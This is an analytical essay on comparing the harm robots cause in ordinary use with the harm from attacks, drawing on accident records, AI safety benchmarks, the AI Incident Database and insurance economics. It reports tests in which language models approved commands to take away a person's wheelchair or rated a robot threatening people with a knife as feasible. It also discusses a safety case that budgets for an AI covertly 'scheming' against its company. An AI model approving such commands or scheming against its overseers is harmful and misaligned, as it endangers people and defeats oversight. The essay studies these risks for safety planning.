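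An even bigger problem is that industry statistics count robots, not the hours they run, and the hours with people nearby matter most. Suppose a fenced robot arm runs for 6,000 hours a year and people enter its enclosure for 20 of them. If all its accidents happen during those 20 hours, the accident rate per hour with people inside is 300 times the rate per operating hour. A company that removes the fence and lets people work beside a similar arm all day can't assume the old accident rate per robot-year will hold.

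Most near misses go unrecorded. If a pallet falls in an empty aisle, there is no injury to report, but the event would help in estimating how often robots do dangerous things. Robotaxi data come closest to filling this gap. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A warehouse would rarely record a contact that gentle. But even Waymo's public data don't include cases where a car stops just short of a pedestrian.

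### Do AI models notice danger?

Few records exist for robots that follow instructions, so researchers have tested the language models instead. Rumaisa Azeem, Andrew Hundt and colleagues at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon gave language models everyday scenarios, such as helping someone in a kitchen or an older person at home. They also gave the models harmful tasks, based partly on FBI reports about abuse involving technology, such as stalking with hidden trackers.

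According to The Robot Report's *Popular AI models aren't ready to safely run robots, say CMU researchers* (2025), the AI models tested overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several also rated it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, though rating an act feasible doesn't necessarily mean approving it. The researchers first released the paper in 2024, so the models they tested are old.

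Most of these requests would come from someone who wants to hurt or control another person, so a failure is better evidence about attacks than about ordinary use. The wheelchair request is a partial exception, because a carer might ask a robot to move a wheelchair out of the way without realising that the wheelchair's owner is about to stand up.

ASIMOV-2.0, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), is a closer test of ordinary danger. The researchers took descriptions of real injuries from the emergency departments of about 100 US hospitals and used an AI model to turn them into short scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could point at him and tell her. The tested model has to name the most likely injury, judge how bad it would be, and decide whether the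 robot's action would help. Five people answered the same questions for each scenario, and the researchers discarded those on which the five disagreed too much.

The test has 319 written scenarios, 287 computer-generated videos and 164 images. Each image comes with a rule about the robot's limits, such as the maximum weight it can lift, and the model must point only to objects the rule allows. The results are for leading models from September 2025.

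| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether the danger is highly severe | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge how the robot's action would change the danger | 74% correct, best models |
| Judge how severe the danger would be after the action | 66% correct, best models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
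| Point only to objects the robot can safely handle | Broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of images |

The models were better at recognising danger in general than at judging how their own actions would affect it, the skill a robot most needs. They also did worse with videos than with text, with accuracy dropping by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. Smaller models generally scored lower, which is a concern because robots often need a small, fast model that can run on board.

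These weaknesses may be fixable. Letting the models reason for longer reduced rule-breaking, and training a robotics model on 200 extra examples brought its rate of rule-breaking below that of every other model tested. However, the researchers work mainly at Google DeepMind and used Google's models to write the scenarios and generate the videos. This could have favoured Gemini, which did much better on video than its competitors. The problem also isn't clearly solved in newer models, since none refused an ordinary but dangerous request in Sun and Zhang's 2026 tests.

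### Why a failed test item isn't an injury

The best models misjudged 26% of the actions in ASIMOV-2.0, but this figure doesn't measure how often a robot acts dangerously. People rated only 41 of the 319 proposed actions as making an injury more likely. The others reduced the danger, removed it or made no difference. A model that mistakes a useless action for a helpful one fails the item, but a robot that made the same mistake might only waste a few seconds.

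The scenarios are also far more dangerous than daily life. Human raters saw a risk of injury in all but 6 of the 319. Hospital records contain only cases where someone got hurt, so they omit the many times a child was near a pill case and nothing happened. A company would need to know how often its robots meet such situations to convert a failure rate into accidents per hour.

Jindal and colleagues also rebalanced the injuries so that common types wouldn't crowd out rare ones. This is sensible in a test but distorts the average. Suppose 90% of real dangers are falls and 10% are poisonings, and a model misses 2% of the falls and 20% of the poisonings. It would miss 11% of dangers in a test with equal numbers of each, but only 3.8% in use.

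The earlier version of the benchmark, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), includes some deliberately harder questions. A language model changed scenarios by adding a detail that reversed the correct answer, which produced less obvious cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Models will fail these questions more often than typical instructions.

Errors in image tests are linked even less directly to injuries. Under one rule, the gripper can't lift an object that would rotate out of its grasp. A robot that breaks this rule will probably drop something, but the test doesn't specify what it drops, from what height or whether anyone is underneath. The same steps between error and injury are missing in laboratory attacks.

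Test scores can still help compare models, since one that misses twice as many dangers as another on a representative test will probably cause more accidents in the same job. The scores also cast further doubt on Failure-First's 90% refusal rate, at least for robots that rely on the model alone.

### Checking 0.06 dangerous actions an hour

In Failure-First's base case, each robot carries out 0.06 contextually dangerous instructions an hour, or 120 over 2,000 hours, roughly a year of single shifts. If 2% of them hurt someone, as in the invented fleet, each robot would injure 2.4 people a year. The roughly 380,000 industrial robots in the US would then cause about 900,000 injuries a year. This estimate is clearly far too high, at around a third of all the injuries and illnesses that private American employers recorded in 2023.

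An analyst can instead work backwards from recorded injuries to find how rarely a dangerous action must hurt someone:

**Dangerous actions per injury = 120 ÷ injuries per robot-year**

| Record used | Injuries per million robot-years | Dangerous actions per injury |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents with US stationary robots, as reported | 22 | 5.5 million |
| The same, doubled for missing states | 45 | 2.7 million |
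| The same, if only 1 injury in 100 was severe and reported | 4,500 | 27,000 |
| Waymo injury crashes | 20,000 | 6,000 |

The last row assumes that Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour, so their 271.3 million miles took about 18 million hours. It also counts each injury crash as one injury.

These numbers don't disprove the 0.06 figure. The records come largely from fenced machines that don't take instructions, and one injury per 27,000 dangerous actions is believable if robots mostly work away from people. But one injury in several million actions is hard to believe for a robot that moves among people all day. An operator who accepts the 0.06 figure would have to explain what prevents nearly all of the harm.

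The check also shows that the 0.06 is useful mainly for new kinds of robot that have no injury record yet. For other robots, injury records directly measure the event rate multiplied by the probability of harm. If robots turned out to behave dangerously ten times as often as previously thought, the recorded injuries would stay the same, so the estimated probability of harm per dangerous action would fall to a tenth of its earlier value.

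Using recorded rates would also change the estimate for the invented fleet. Its 8 injuries a year among 1,000 robots correspond to 8,000 per million robot-years, far above the recorded rate for severe factory accidents but below Waymo's rate. At 45 per million, the fleet would have one severe accident about every 22 years. With a severity of 5, that would be about 0.2 units of expected harm a year, less than the 2 units from attacks on single robots in the original example. The ranking would reverse, but only because a recorded accident rate is being compared with an invented attack rate. When records are used for both, ordinary use ranks as more harmful, since robots in ordinary use have killed dozens of workers and there is no confirmed injury from a hijacked robot.

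### Sorting AI incidents by intention

The AI Incident Database, the collection of press reports that lists the Ecovacs hijackings, is a broader source. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 incidents from the database to identify six ways AI causes harm, then checked the categories against a random sample of 200.

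| Intentional harm | Unintentional harm |
|---|---|
| Harm by design, such as an AI weapon | AI failure, such as an error or malfunction |
| Misuse of an AI system by its user | Failure of human oversight |
| Attack on an AI system | Integration harm, when a working system is in the wrong setting |

AI failure was the most prominent category in the database. Most of the recorded attacks on AI systems were experiments that hurt nobody, including one in which researchers showed they could steer a Tesla into oncoming traffic. This fits the view that ordinary use causes most of the harm. Warehouse robots that work properly but make people work too fast are a close parallel to integration harm.

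The study's division between intentional and unintentional harm doesn't quite match the division between attacks and accidents. Military drones would count as intentional harm, and including them could make intentional harm from embodied AI much larger than accidental harm, but that difference would not show how much harm hacked forklifts cause. Hoffmann also counted cases as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent, which raises the unintentional share.

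The shares of reports in this database can't be used to estimate how often robots cause harm. Most of its incidents are harms from software, such as fake pornographic images or wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and there is no record of how many hours each system ran. Hoffmann also warns that the database overrepresents attention-grabbing incidents because it depends on journalists.

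The resulting bias could be very large. Suppose 100 press reports about robots cover 80 accidents and 20 attacks. If journalists report one attack in 10 but only one accident in 1,000, those reports represent 80,000 accidents and 200 attacks. The true ratio of accidents to attacks would then be 400 to 1, rather than the 4 to 1 in the press. An analyst would still have to find out how badly each event hurt people.

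## What the comparison can decide about safety spending

A company has to set its safety budget knowing fairly little about ordinary accidents and almost nothing about attacks. The invented fleet shows why it is hard to work out which of the two causes more harm, and why the company often doesn't need to know this to decide where to spend the money.

### The ranking with honest ranges

With a fleet compromise every 20 years, attacks on the invented fleet caused more expected harm than ordinary use, by 12 units a year to 8. But an analyst with no record of such compromises might be able to say only that they happen between once in 200 years and once in 5. Each compromise causes 200 units of expected harm (10% of 2,000), so fleet compromises add between 1 and 40 units a year. Adding the 2 units from attacks on single robots gives a total of 3 to 42 units for attacks, so the analyst can't tell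 whether they cause more expected harm than the 8 units from ordinary use.

The break-even value is the rate at which the two are equal:

**(8 − 2) ÷ 200 = 0.03 fleet compromises a year, or about one in 33 years**

This is well inside the range. If ordinary use could cause from 4 to 16 units, the break-even rate would vary from once in 100 years to once in 14 years.

With a break-even value, the analyst only has to decide whether compromises happen more or less often than once in 33 years, but that still takes judgement. *Towards modelling cost and risks of infrequent events in the cargo screening* (2013) cites Farrow and Shapiro's argument that some subjective probabilities remain in any analysis of rare security events, even when they are explicit in the model.

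### Multiplying three uncertain numbers

The other two terms are also uncertain. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident in each range below. Each middle value is the same factor above the low end as it is below the high end.

| Term for fleet compromises | Low | Middle | High | Factor on either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 32 years | 1 in 5 years | 6.3 |
| Share causing harm | 2% | 10% | 50% | 5 |
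| Severity | 300 | 775 | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The severity range runs from one moderate injury for each of 300 people in the warehouse to the 2,000 units in the original example.

Multiplying the three low values gives 0.03 units a year, and multiplying the three high values gives 200. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. A better method is to combine the factors on a logarithmic scale:

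**Combined factor = e^√((ln 6.3)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2.6)²) ≈ 14**

The middle values multiply to about 2.4 units a year, with a 90% range of roughly 0.2 to 34 if the errors are independent. If they aren't, for example because one pessimistic expert supplied all three ranges, the true range is closer to the wider range.

Multiplying the three middle values gives 2.4 units, and adding 2 for attacks on single robots brings the total for attacks to 4.4, compared with 8 for ordinary use. But the average of the whole range is about 9 units, assuming a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, because the high values raise the average far more than the low values reduce it. Using that average brings the total for attacks to about 11 units, which is more than ordinary use. There is still about a 70% chance that the true expected harm from attacks is below 8. All of these results come from the same three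 ranges, so reporting only the 8 and the 4.4 would imply much more precision than the evidence allows.

### Which number is worth finding out?

The analyst can see which term matters most by returning to the version of the fleet where expected harm is 12 from attacks and 8 from ordinary use, and changing one term at a time.

| Term | Range | Harm from attacks across the range | Break-even value |
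|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of fleet compromises | 1 in 200 years to 1 in 5 | 3 to 42 units | 1 in 33 years |
| Share of compromises causing harm | 2% to 50% | 4 to 52 units | 6% |
| Severity of a compromise | 300 to 2,000 | 3.5 to 12 units | 1,200 |
| Attempts on single robots | 0.5 to 8 a year | 10.5 to 18 units | None |

A term can change the ranking only if its range includes the break-even value. The number of attempts on single robots can't change it, because fleet compromises alone already cause 10 units of harm. The company could therefore count those attempts for years without affecting the ranking.

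The share of compromises that cause harm affects the comparison most, and it is easier to study than the rate of compromises. Engineers can take over one of the company's own robots and check whether they can override its speed limit or emergency stop. If they can't, the share is probably near the bottom of the range. No comparable test would show how often attackers will break in.

### A purchase can be clear when the ranking isn't

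US officials faced a similar problem in 2007, when they proposed stricter identity documents for people entering the country by land from elsewhere in the Americas. They could estimate the cost but not how many attacks the rule would prevent. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, calculated how much the rule would have to reduce terrorism losses to pay for itself:

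**Critical risk reduction = annual cost of the measure ÷ expected annual loss without it**

LaTourrette and Willis took the expected loss from a model that Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a catastrophe-modeling company, had built for insurers. The loss came to between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries, so the rule would have to cut terrorism losses by 7% to 13%. These percentages are inversely proportional to the expected loss, so halving the loss would double them. They stress that the calculation doesn't show whether the rule would achieve any such reduction.

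The same calculation works for robots. At roughly $600,000 for a moderate injury, attacks that cause 3 to 42 units of harm a year cost between $1.8 million and $25.2 million. To justify its price, a security measure that costs $500,000 a year has to remove 28% of that harm at the low end but only 2% at the high end. If engineers are confident that it removes at least 30%, it is worth buying even though nobody knows whether attacks or accidents cause more harm. If it removes only 10%, the decision depends on how much harm attacks cause, because the measure would save between $180,000 and $2.5 million a year.

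### Should spending follow the shares of harm?

Failure-First argues for "proportional resource allocation" between attacks and ordinary use. It claims that the AI safety community's current spending is out of proportion to the harm by about two orders of magnitude, though it gives no spending figures. It bases this argument on its estimate that stopping every attack would remove at most 1.6% of the total harm.

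But even an accurate share of harm isn't enough to set a budget. The company needs to know how much harm each measure removes for its price:

**Harm removed per unit of cost = expected harm × fraction removed ÷ cost**

In the base example, before the fleet compromise was added, ordinary use caused 8 units of harm and attacks caused 2. Suppose the company can afford one of two equally priced measures. A software fix would remove 90% of the harm from attacks, or 1.8 units. Better training for warehouse staff would remove 10% of the harm from ordinary use, or 0.8 units. The fix would prevent more than twice as much harm, although it addresses the smaller problem. The training would have to remove 22.5% of the harm from ordinary use to match it.

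This is quite realistic for robots, because some security flaws are cheap to fix. For example, giving each robot its own password may cost very little compared with teaching a robot to recognise every dangerous situation in a warehouse.

Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, call a system "defensible" if a modest investment can greatly reduce the damage from an attack or disruption. They point out that reducing a vulnerability isn't always cost-effective. How defensible a system is depends partly on whether the threat is random or adapts to the defence. The 1.8 units in the example must therefore be what remains after some attackers switch targets.

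Failure-First is partly right. In the base example, no measure against attacks can prevent more than 2 units of harm, while measures against accidents could prevent up to 8. Once the fix is in place, attacks cause only 0.2 units, and further spending on preventing them is mostly wasted. The larger source of harm should also come first when fixes for attacks are expensive, or when measures of both kinds work about equally well.

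Suppose every $100,000 removes 20% of the remaining harm from whichever source the company spends it on. Spending the first $700,000 entirely on ordinary use works best and leaves 3.7 units of total harm. Dividing it in proportion to each source's share of the harm, with $560,000 for ordinary use and $140,000 for attacks, leaves 3.8. Spending it all on attacks leaves 8.4. Proportional spending is therefore a decent rule of thumb for a company that doesn't know which measures work best, but it does badly when one source has a cheap fix.

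Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* compares measures in this way for a single threat, a repeat of the 11 September attacks. It examines a plan that would spend $13.5 million a year on a second cockpit barrier for every US airliner, double the budget for armed pilots to $44 million, and cut funding for air marshals by 75%, to $300 million. Overall, the changes would save roughly $865 million a year. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much risk each measure removes for its cost, not on the size of the terrorist threat, since all three measures address the same threat.

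### Measures that overlap

Ranking measures by what each saves alone can still waste money. Suppose the company can afford two measures at the same price. The software fix saves 1.8 units, a system that monitors the network for intruders saves 1.6 (80% of the harm from attacks), and the staff training saves 0.8. A manager who picks the two largest savings buys the fix and the monitoring. But the fix leaves only 0.2 units of harm from attacks, of which the monitoring removes 0.16, so the pair saves 1.96 units, while the fix and the training together save 2.6.

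*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) makes a related criticism of priority lists in homeland security and other fields. Working down a ranked list fails to get the most risk reduction for the money when the benefits of the measures are uncertain and correlated. For example, two defences that rely on the same intrusion detector may fail at the same time. Cox recommends choosing measures together, as a portfolio.

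There is also a theoretical limit on how much security is worth buying. According to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), Gordon and Loeb showed for two broad families of defences that the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. A simple case shows where the figure comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same small fraction *k* of the remaining loss, which starts at *L*. After spending *z* dollars, the company has an expected loss of L × e^(−kz). It should stop when the next dollar saves only a dollar, which gives

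**z ÷ L = ln(kL) ÷ (kL)**

The right-hand side is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. In the base example, attacks cost $1.2 million a year, so the company shouldn't spend more than about $440,000 a year on preventing them. With the range of 3 to 42 units, the limit could be anywhere from about $660,000 to $9.3 million. The best amount may be much lower than the limit. The limit covers only the losses included in *L*, so a company that leaves out injuries to visitors will spend too little.

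### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

Some measures reduce harm from both sources, so the company can judge them without knowing which source causes more. In the base example, a force limit that halves the severity of every injury would prevent 5 units of expected harm, 4 from ordinary use and 1 from attacks. If the estimate for attacks were between 3 and 42 units, the limit would prevent between 5.5 and 25 units in total.

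Even if attackers could always switch the limit off, it would still prevent 4 units of harm in ordinary use, more than twice as much as the software fix. Lost output also matters, since a weaker or slower robot may move fewer pallets.

Failure-First recommends force limits, workspace monitoring and restrictions on where and how a robot may operate. It presents these as measures against harm from ordinary use and adds that they are available with current technology. If they also work during an attack, they provide more safety for the money than the paper's argument suggests.

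Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) take this approach further for household robots in *Failing Gracefully*. They assume that some failures are inevitable and that the robot can't detect them in advance. They therefore ignore the probability of failure (the event rate in the expected-harm formula) and try to make each failure less harmful by reducing the other two terms. For example, a robot carrying hot water down a hallway would hold the bottle on the side away from a person.

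The method considers the robot's body, the object it carries and anything inside that object, and pairs each with every person or thing nearby. When the robot plans a movement, it looks for the path with the lowest total of

**Cost of moving + w × Σ (probability of a harmful contact if the robot fails × severity of that contact)**

where *w* sets how much the robot cares about safety compared with efficiency. The researchers estimate the probability of contact from geometry. They compare the outlines of the carried object and the thing below it, as seen from above, and calculate how much they overlap.

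The experiment covered only one kind of failure, a simulated robot arm dropping an object, on four paths across a table. Fragile or important objects had a severity of 10 and ordinary ones a severity of 2. The simulation ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance of a drop each time, or about 15 drops per path.

| Path | Cost of moving | Predicted harm | Harm observed in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
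| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The prediction correctly identified the safest path and the most harmful one. But it rated path 1 as slightly safer than path 3, when path 1 did about eight times as much harm in the simulation. With so few drops, chance may explain some of this mismatch. With *w* set to 1, the method also chooses path 2, the most harmful of the four, because its total is 1.710 and path 3's is 1.722. Choosing path 3 instead would have raised the movement cost by about 6% and reduced the observed harm by 93%. The idea is sensible, but this version isn't ready to guide a real robot around a kitchen, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes complete knowledge of the objects nearby.

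How much of this helps against attackers depends on what they control. An attacker who can only crash the robot's software or open its gripper causes failures much like ordinary faults, because the robot is still following the careful path it planned, but the attacker can choose when they happen. Suppose one path is harmless at 99 moments out of 100 and has a potential harm of 10 at the other, while a second path has a potential harm of 0.5 throughout. Random faults do less harm on the first path, with an average of 0.1 compared with 0.5, but an attacker who waits for the worst moment does 20 times as much harm there as on the second path. A planner designed with attackers in mind would try to reduce the potential harm at the worst moment as well as the total.

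An attacker who controls the robot's motion can ignore the planned path and move the hot water over someone's head, so the method offers no protection against such an attack. Reducing the consequences in ways that software cannot undo, such as putting a lid on the bottle, can still help.

### Giving each source its own limit

A company can also avoid the comparison by setting a maximum for each source of harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does this for RobotCorp, a fictional manufacturer whose robots share workspaces with people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI agent to write code for its products. It has drafted a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, to show that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable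 harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

The researchers divide the 1 in 10,000 as follows:

| Source of harm | Highest acceptable probability over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| AI scheming, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |

Scheming means the AI covertly and intentionally pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's. The two limits for harm without malice add up to 1 in 20,000, the same as the limit for harm with malice. Harm with several causes counts only under the dominant one to avoid double counting, but the researchers haven't tested this rule on mixed cases.

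RobotCorp can use an equal split without knowing whether attacks or ordinary use are more dangerous, because each team has to show that harm from its own source stays below that source's limit. Separate limits also prevent a company from neglecting attacks just because accidents are more common.

The 1 in 10,000 figure has not been derived from anything, though, and the researchers list this as an open problem. Willis (2007), in *Guiding Resource Allocations Based on Terrorism Risk*, calls setting tolerable levels of risk one of the most contentious decisions in risk management. An equal split may also be wasteful. If mistakes turned out to be cheap to prevent, RobotCorp could keep the same total by tightening the limit for mistakes to 1 in 100,000 and relaxing the one for scheming to 1 in 25,000.

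Limits of this kind do not account for how far a harm exceeds the threshold. With a $10 million threshold, an $11 million accident and a billion-dollar attack are equally unacceptable. Two sources of harm could meet the same limit and still differ a hundredfold in expected harm.

Setting a limit also doesn't make it easier to prove that a source stays below it. To show from a clean record alone, with 95% confidence, that malice causes unacceptable harm in fewer than 1 in 20,000 three-month periods, RobotCorp would need about 60,000 such periods, or 15,000 years. It would have to rely on engineering arguments and tests instead. Comparing estimates requires less precision when one source's estimate is much higher than the other's, but it doesn't help when the ranges overlap as much as they do in the invented fleet.

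### What insurers would need

An insurer that covers a robot fleet against every cause of injury can calculate its average loss from the total, without knowing whether attacks or accidents cause more harm. But it also needs to know how the losses are distributed, and the distribution is very different for attacks and accidents.

An insurer covering 100 fleets like the invented one would see about 800 moderate injuries a year from ordinary use. If the injuries were independent, the total would usually stay within about 60 of that, so the insurer could set a premium from a few years of claims. Each fleet would also have a harmful compromise once in 200 years, costing $1.2 billion. The insurer would face one of these roughly every two years if the fleets all ran different software, but if they all ran the same software, it might instead face a single $120 billion loss once in 200 years. The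 average is $600 million a year either way, but few insurers could survive a $120 billion loss.

To price both sources, an insurer would therefore need:

- the hours that robots work near people, and claims that record what the robot was doing;
- logs good enough to distinguish a hijacked robot from a faulty one;
- a list of which fleets share software, a model or a cloud service;
- some estimate of how often attackers compromise a fleet, and of the largest loss that could follow.

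Only the estimate of attacks would have to come mainly from judgement. Insurers already accept estimates based on judgement for terrorism. LaTourrette and Willis explain that the RMS model gets its attack probabilities from experts, who review terrorists' intentions and capabilities twice a year. Its damage estimates come from physical modelling. The model leaves out injuries to people who aren't employees and liability claims, both of which could be among the largest losses from a hijacked delivery robot or robotaxi.

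Terrorism insurance in the US also depends on the government taking a share of the largest losses. In a paper from before the scheme's 2015 renewal, RMS put that share at 85% of a layer of losses worth up to $100 billion. The scheme covers only acts that the government certifies as terrorism, so hijacking a thousand robots without a terrorist motive probably wouldn't qualify.

The cause of an injury matters even more when a policy excludes some causes. Many property and liability policies exclude cyberattacks, and many cyber policies exclude bodily injury. A company with both kinds of policy could therefore have no coverage for a worker hurt by a hijacked forklift, and it might spend years arguing with the insurer over whether the forklift was hijacked.

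Failure-First advises insurers to ask for an assessment of the robot's physical surroundings, documented operating limits and a statement of the remaining risk, as well as attack test results. This is good advice for pricing the risk of ordinary use. The paper also claims that certificates of resistance to attack barely reduce an insurer's risk, but this is true only if attacks cause a tiny share of the harm. If an insurer's customers all use the same robot software, the most useful evidence could be a test showing that one stolen password can't unlock every fleet.
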